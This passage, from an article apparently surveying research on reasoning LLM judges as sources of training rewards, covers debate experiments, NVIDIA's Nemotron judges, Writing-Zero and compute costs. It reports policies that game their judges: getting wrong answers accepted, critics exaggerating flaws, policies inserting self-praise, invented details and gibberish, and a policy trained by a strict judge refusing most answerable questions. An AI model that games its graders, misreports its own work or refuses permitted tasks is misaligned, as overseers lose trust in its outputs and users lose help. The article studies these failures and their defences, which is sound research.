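The judge's replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. The judge never changed, so the policy's solutions must have caused this. A developer can therefore allow a judge to reason at length and still get little reasoning, because the policy may learn to write solutions that the judge accepts without much checking.

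### How much debate recovered

With the critic present, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

As before, $a$ is the share of solutions that are right, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share $p$ of all solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, even if most solutions are right and it accepts nearly all of them.

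Peak accuracy on unseen problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. That is a gain of about 2 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and Kenton pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, but trained on the true answers only once, so the 45% could easily shift.

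The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, so a developer without an answer key would lose little by stopping late.

Slower learning may explain some of this stability. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline trained as slowly might also have taken longer to exploit the judge. However, slower learning can't easily explain the higher peak, and accuracy under debate had already levelled off about 40% of the way through the run.

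### Why the critic had to be brief

The critic's private reasoning had no length limit, but the judge saw at most 50, 100 or 150 words of its argument, depending on the run. Longer critiques lost reward. In early trials without this limit, the critiques grew, the critic won on almost every problem, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge was apparently giving credit for length. If the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, the solver earns no more for a right answer than for a wrong one, so its reward doesn't train it to be accurate.

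The critic has an advantage because it writes after seeing the solution, while the solver has to anticipate any criticism. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws, though they also pointed out real gaps. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because agreeing with the solver earned no reward.

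Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They also cite parallel work in which solvers became more accurate even as critics increasingly misled the judge. But a 150-word limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, and the team expects critics to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them.

The judge is part of the problem. A critic trained with the answer key learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward instead depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

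### Changing the judge's own reasoning

The DeepMind team also tested the judge with less reasoning, but not with more. They kept the same underlying model, switched off its chain of thought and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The baseline policy then exploited the judge much faster, and the judge was also less reliable in debates.

This comes close to the test that the Meta and Yale experiment lacked, because the judge's training is the same in both settings. It is good evidence that a judge's reasoning can slow reward hacking, at least in maths. It doesn't show whether reasoning for longer than usual would help further, and the ordinary judge's reasoning didn't keep the baseline from failing.

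Letting the solver reply to the critique made up for some of the weakened judge's lost reasoning. With a reply, the weakened judge trained a policy almost as accurate as the one the ordinary judge trained with a critique alone. Adding a reply made no difference for the ordinary judge in early trials.

The team also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, keeping the number of verdicts roughly the same. This did not help. The policy exploited the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness.

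It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training in 2026 by having judges pick the best of many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6. On programming problems, picking by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented that. Also selecting the strongest critiques added almost nothing. In DeepMind's experiments, by contrast, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. A likely reason for the difference is that a solver in training keeps adapting until it can beat a fixed critic, while picking among existing solutions doesn't change the solver.

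Arcadia also tested whether the benefit came only from extra tokens by giving the solver as much additional thinking as a debate would use. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs. These tests covered 28 questions and used answer-only judges. A judge may also be too weak to benefit from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped only judges above a threshold of ability.

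### From maths to taste and advice

The danger of policies fooling judges probably carries over to tasks without checkable answers better than the remedies do. A policy that can get a judge to accept $5+8+28=31$ should find it at least as easy to get a poor essay accepted, since an essay has no sum to check. The DeepMind team also found signs that tricks learned on some problems carry over easily to new ones. The gap between results on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when a judge gave the rewards than when the answer key did. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific.

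Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar pattern outside maths. In 814 runs, they trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy learned it for that question only. But one strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. The policy then refused 98% of new questions of this kind that it could answer before training. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss.

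Preferences about form also spread to new questions. A grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on these questions in all eight runs. Judgements of taste are largely about form and kind, so a judge's dislike of unhappy endings, for example, could shape everything a policy writes. But Yue and Vance didn't test creative work, and their policies chose between answering and abstaining.

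Zhou's remedy depends on comparing the judge's final answer with the policy's. If the task were to write a retirement speech, the judge could still write its own before reading the policy's, but the policy's speech could be good without matching it. Zhou suggests that judges might instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, and leaves this to future work.

Debate doesn't need a matching answer, so it is easier to apply to advice or fiction. But in maths, the critic helped by pointing to a step that the judge could check. For a speech, a criticism might be that a joke will embarrass the colleague, and the judge would have to decide whether that was fair or a nitpick. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect judges to find it substantially harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones in such domains. They propose to measure debate there with a more powerful judge instead of an answer key. This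 would bring back the problem that the Meta and Yale policies exposed, since the same text could also fool the stronger judge.

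## Reasoning judges in the training of released models, and their cost

Developers have started using thinking judges even though experimental results are still mixed. In December 2025, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight model for chat, coding and agent tasks, and described in detail how a thinking judge supplied its rewards for chat. NVIDIA's description includes no comparison with a judge that uses less compute, so it doesn't show that the judge's reasoning was worth the extra compute.

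### The judge behind Nemotron 3 Nano

According to NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA built the judge from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a reasoning model that uses 22 billion parameters per token. Each token from the judge therefore takes about seven times as much arithmetic as a token from the model being trained.

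The judge reads a conversation and two possible replies, and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it by GRPO on human comparisons from HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, plus synthetic safety examples, with the reward

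$$R = -10F - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |r - r^*|$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the helpfulness scores, $r$ is the ranking score, and the stars mark the correct labels. $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A judge will rarely get all three numbers right by chance, so this reward reinforces fewer lucky guesses than a two-way verdict, though it doesn't check the reasoning.

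To train the policy, NVIDIA sampled 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which took 16. Each response appeared once in first position and once in second, and its base reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores. If the helpfulness scores in a comparison were equal, the ranking score $r$ broke the tie, and the first response gained $3.5 - r$ while the second gained $r - 3.5$.

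With four retirement speeches, some made-up results might be:

| Comparison | Helpfulness scores | Ranking score | Scores after any tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4, 3 | 3 | 4, 3 |
| B and C | 3, 3 | 4 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| C and D | 4, 2 | 2 | 4, 2 |
| D and A | 2, 4 | 5 | 2, 4 |

The rewards are 4 for A, 2.75 for B, 3.75 for C and 2 for D. A and C are the best two speeches, but the judge never compares them. C is slightly behind because the judge scored it lower next to B than next to D, so different pairings might have put C first. The tie-break also forces a choice between two equally helpful speeches, which always end up at least a point apart because the ranking scale has no midpoint.

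The policy reasons before it answers, and its reasoning grew rapidly during this training, although the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA doesn't count this as reward hacking, but chat rarely needs so much reasoning. It therefore added a length adjustment to the reward. If $\ell$ is the length of a response's reasoning, the trainer calculates

$$w = 1 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

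within the group, subtracts the group's average $w$, and adds half the result to the reward. It does the same for the length of the answer. The response with the shortest reasoning also earns a bonus of 0.5 if its base reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group, and so does the one with the shortest answer. A good response that is shortest on both counts can gain 2 points over the longest one, which is half the range of the helpfulness scale. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

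The finished model scored 72.1 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-V2 and 63.2 on creative writing, compared with 49.6 and 66.0 for a Qwen3 model of similar size. The answers were graded by GPT-4.1, which the Meta and Yale policies had fooled on the same benchmark. The scores also reflect every stage of training, so they don't show how much the judge contributed.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026), another NVIDIA team, Yang, Liu and colleagues, started from the same pretrained model and used the same kind of judge and the same length controls. But their judge compared all 120 pairs of responses to each prompt, which they expected to give a higher-quality signal. At 128 prompts per step, that is 15,360 comparisons instead of 2,048. This stage of training lasted only about 30 steps.

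Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 88.2 on Arena-Hard-V2's hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing, about 16 points above Nemotron 3 Nano on each. But the two models differ in nearly every stage after pretraining, and neither team tested the circle against all pairs. A side experiment gives a better idea of what the judge's rewards can do, because every run began from the same checkpoint:

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
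|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Judge's rewards, 100 steps | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Judge's rewards, 160 steps | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation, 52 steps | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Training with the judge raised the creative-writing score, as graded by GPT-4.1, by about 30 points. In the last row, the policy wrote its own responses, and the reward for each token was a teacher model's log-probability for it minus the policy's. The judge still contributed indirectly, because one of the three teachers had already trained on its rewards. The 52 steps don't include that teacher's training, but a developer who already has such a teacher can transfer much of the benefit to another model without calling the judge again.

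The code-repair result doesn't depend on scoring by GPT-4.1, because SWE-bench Verified uses tests to decide whether a repair works. Most of the training examples for code repair came without a way to run the code, so the team had gpt-oss-120b judge the repairs. Success on the benchmark rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with one set of tools and from 49.8% to 50.8% with another. Rewards from a reasoning judge can therefore improve performance on tasks scored by tests, although the gains here were small.

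Neither NVIDIA team compares its judge with an answer-only judge, a scalar reward model or a smaller thinking judge when describing its chat training. NVIDIA may have made such comparisons privately, and its adoption of the method shows that the method is workable. But adoption is weak evidence that the reasoning helps, particularly since NVIDIA makes the chips used for the extra computation. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), about a later NVIDIA model, raises a similar problem with training data. Most published recipes mix several datasets, so readers can't tell from them what any one dataset adds.

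### Writing-Zero: one reference per group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also avoids comparing all pairs. Its 32-billion-parameter judge, built at Alibaba, writes principles and a critique before scoring two texts. For each prompt, the trainer picks one of the policy's responses at random as the reference and the judge compares the others with it, so a group of 16 needs only 15 comparisons. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't.

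If the reference is very good or very bad, nearly every response gets the same reward. The trainer discards the prompt when the average reward is above 0.6 or below -0.6. With a judge that ranks the responses consistently, six or seven of the 16 possible references would push the average past these limits, so the trainer would discard about 40% of prompts and their responses. The method still needs only about 25 comparisons per usable prompt, compared with 120 for all pairs. It also loses detail, since a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

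Jia and colleagues compared this with GRPO using a scalar reward model, starting from a base model and from one they had already fine-tuned:

| Starting model | Source of rewards | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base | Scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Thinking judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Base | Thinking judge, two votes | 8.35 | 3.86 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
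| Fine-tuned | Scalar reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Thinking judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests rank the reward sources differently. The team discounts the 8.87 score because the policy behind it had begun to write gibberish, which WritingBench did not penalise. That policy also wrote about seven times as much unnecessary explanation of its own responses as the one trained with the thinking judge. But the in-house scores come from a reward model that the team trained on preferences from the same test set. When human evaluators compared the two policies that began from the fine-tuned model, they preferred the thinking judge's policy 28 times and the scalar model's 18 times, with 120 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.

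The thinking judge was 7 to 8 points less accurate than the scalar model on two fixed tests of writing preferences. If the in-house scores are right, this is another case of a less accurate judge training a better policy. However, the training algorithm changed along with the judge, so the random reference may explain part of the improvement.

The row with two votes is a rare direct test of voting during policy training. Eight votes had raised the judge's accuracy by 1.7 and 2.8 points on the two fixed tests. Using two votes instead of one doubled the number of judgements in training and raised the policy's in-house score by 0.02.

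### Defences against self-praise

Policies trained against judges often learn to praise their own work. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (*Vero*, April 2026) saw this in models that answer questions about images. Most of Vero's tasks had checkable answers, but the team used Qwen3-32B, with thinking mode off, to judge open-ended ones such as captions. In early runs, the policy added remarks such as "This satisfies all requirements" and invented details, including a 15-pixel gap between two boxes on a screen. Qwen3-32B reads only text, so it couldn't check the gap against the image.

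Sarch and colleagues added "Automatic Failure Conditions" to the judge's instructions, which give any response that evaluates itself the lowest score, 1 out of 10. They report that strict instructions were enough to overcome the reward hacking, but don't count how often it occurred before and after. The average score on three tests of captioning and instruction following rose from 64.8 to 70.6 when training included open-ended tasks, but fell to 47.7 without them, even with helpful system prompts. The team also used Qwen3-32B wherever its evaluations needed a text-only judge, so those scores may share some of the training judge's mistakes.

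Similar instructions failed at Meta and Yale. One possible reason is that a judge supplied all the rewards there, while five of Vero's six task categories had checkable rewards. A rule against self-praise also doesn't prevent tricks that the developer hasn't yet seen.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, for a total of 5 to 25. For some examples, a program checks the prediction independently of the judge and awards either 0 or 25. The team's training reward mixes the judge's scores and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1.

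The policy had learned to insert phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. The program's check, with a one-tenth share, can't always offset an inflated score from the judge. If the ratio is a weighting within each response's reward, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while three undeserved points from the judge raise it by 2.7. The team therefore also tells the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output is predictable, and hides the policy's reasoning from the judge. The team doesn't report how much each measure helped. For a retirement speech, a program could check the length and the colleague's name, but that would leave nearly all of the speech to the judge.

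### What a judgement costs

The high-effort judge in the Meta and Yale experiment wrote about 982 tokens of reasoning per call, and the low-effort one wrote 43. Pointwise scoring of eight responses therefore takes about 7,900 judge tokens per prompt at high effort and 350 at low effort. If a pairwise judge also writes 982 tokens per call, the totals at high effort are:

| What the judge evaluates | Calls for 8 responses | Judge tokens | Calls for 16 responses | Judge tokens |
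|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response alone | 8 | 7,900 | 16 | 15,700 |
| Each against one reference | 7 | 6,900 | 15 | 14,700 |
| Neighbours in a circle | 8 | 7,900 | 16 | 15,700 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 27,500 | 120 | 117,800 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 55,000 | 240 | 235,600 |

Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the thinking judge. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 GPU-hours, as many as the policy. Pairwise training took six times as long, which means 1,200 steps would take about a month on the same hardware.

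Several teams have looked for ways to use fewer comparisons. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the best, worst and median of those that have already arrived, so the number of judge calls grows in proportion to the size of the group. *ArenaRL* (2026) tests five tournament layouts and evaluates those that need fewer comparisons by how closely they reproduce the all-pairs ranking. That ranking also comes from the judge and may be wrong, so reproducing it doesn't guarantee a better policy.

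*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares policies trained with different rewards on long-form writing. Pointwise rewards averaged 38.98 and all-pairs rewards 46.25. A tournament in which small groups of responses compete and the winners advance scored 6.03 points higher than all-pairs rewards, with 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28 and 68 hours of training instead of 89. This shows that comparing every pair isn't always the best use of a judge. It doesn't show that fewer comparisons are better, because the tournament also changes how the judge compares responses.

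### Other uses for the same compute

A developer could also spend the compute on a larger judge. Suppose each judge reads 1,000 tokens of instructions, prompt and response per call. An 8-billion-parameter judge that then writes 982 tokens does about as much arithmetic as a 14-billion-parameter judge that answers immediately, but the thinking judge takes longer because it writes its tokens one at a time.

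Two experiments come close to this comparison, and their results conflict. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the 8-billion-parameter thinking judge did better. In the story experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge finished 142 Elo points ahead, averaged over each run's best five snapshots. In both cases, the reference evaluator resembled the winning kind of judge. Raychev and colleagues say that they did not match compute between judges. Having the judge reason only on difficult items might partly remove the need to choose between the two kinds of judge, but so far the evidence for that comes from fixed tests.

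Shorter judgements would also leave compute for more prompts. If responses average 500 tokens, the policy writes 4,000 tokens for a group of eight. With the judge's tokens included, the total per prompt is about 4,350 for 43-token judgements, 11,900 for long pointwise judgements and 31,500 for long comparisons of all pairs. If a judge token takes as much compute as a policy token, a developer could train on seven prompts with 43-token judgements using the compute needed for one prompt with long comparisons of all pairs. None of these experiments tests whether using the compute this way improves the policy. The 43-token judge also led to severe reward hacking, so spending the saved compute on more training steps could take the policy further past its peak. Using it for a wider range of prompts over the same number of steps might work better.
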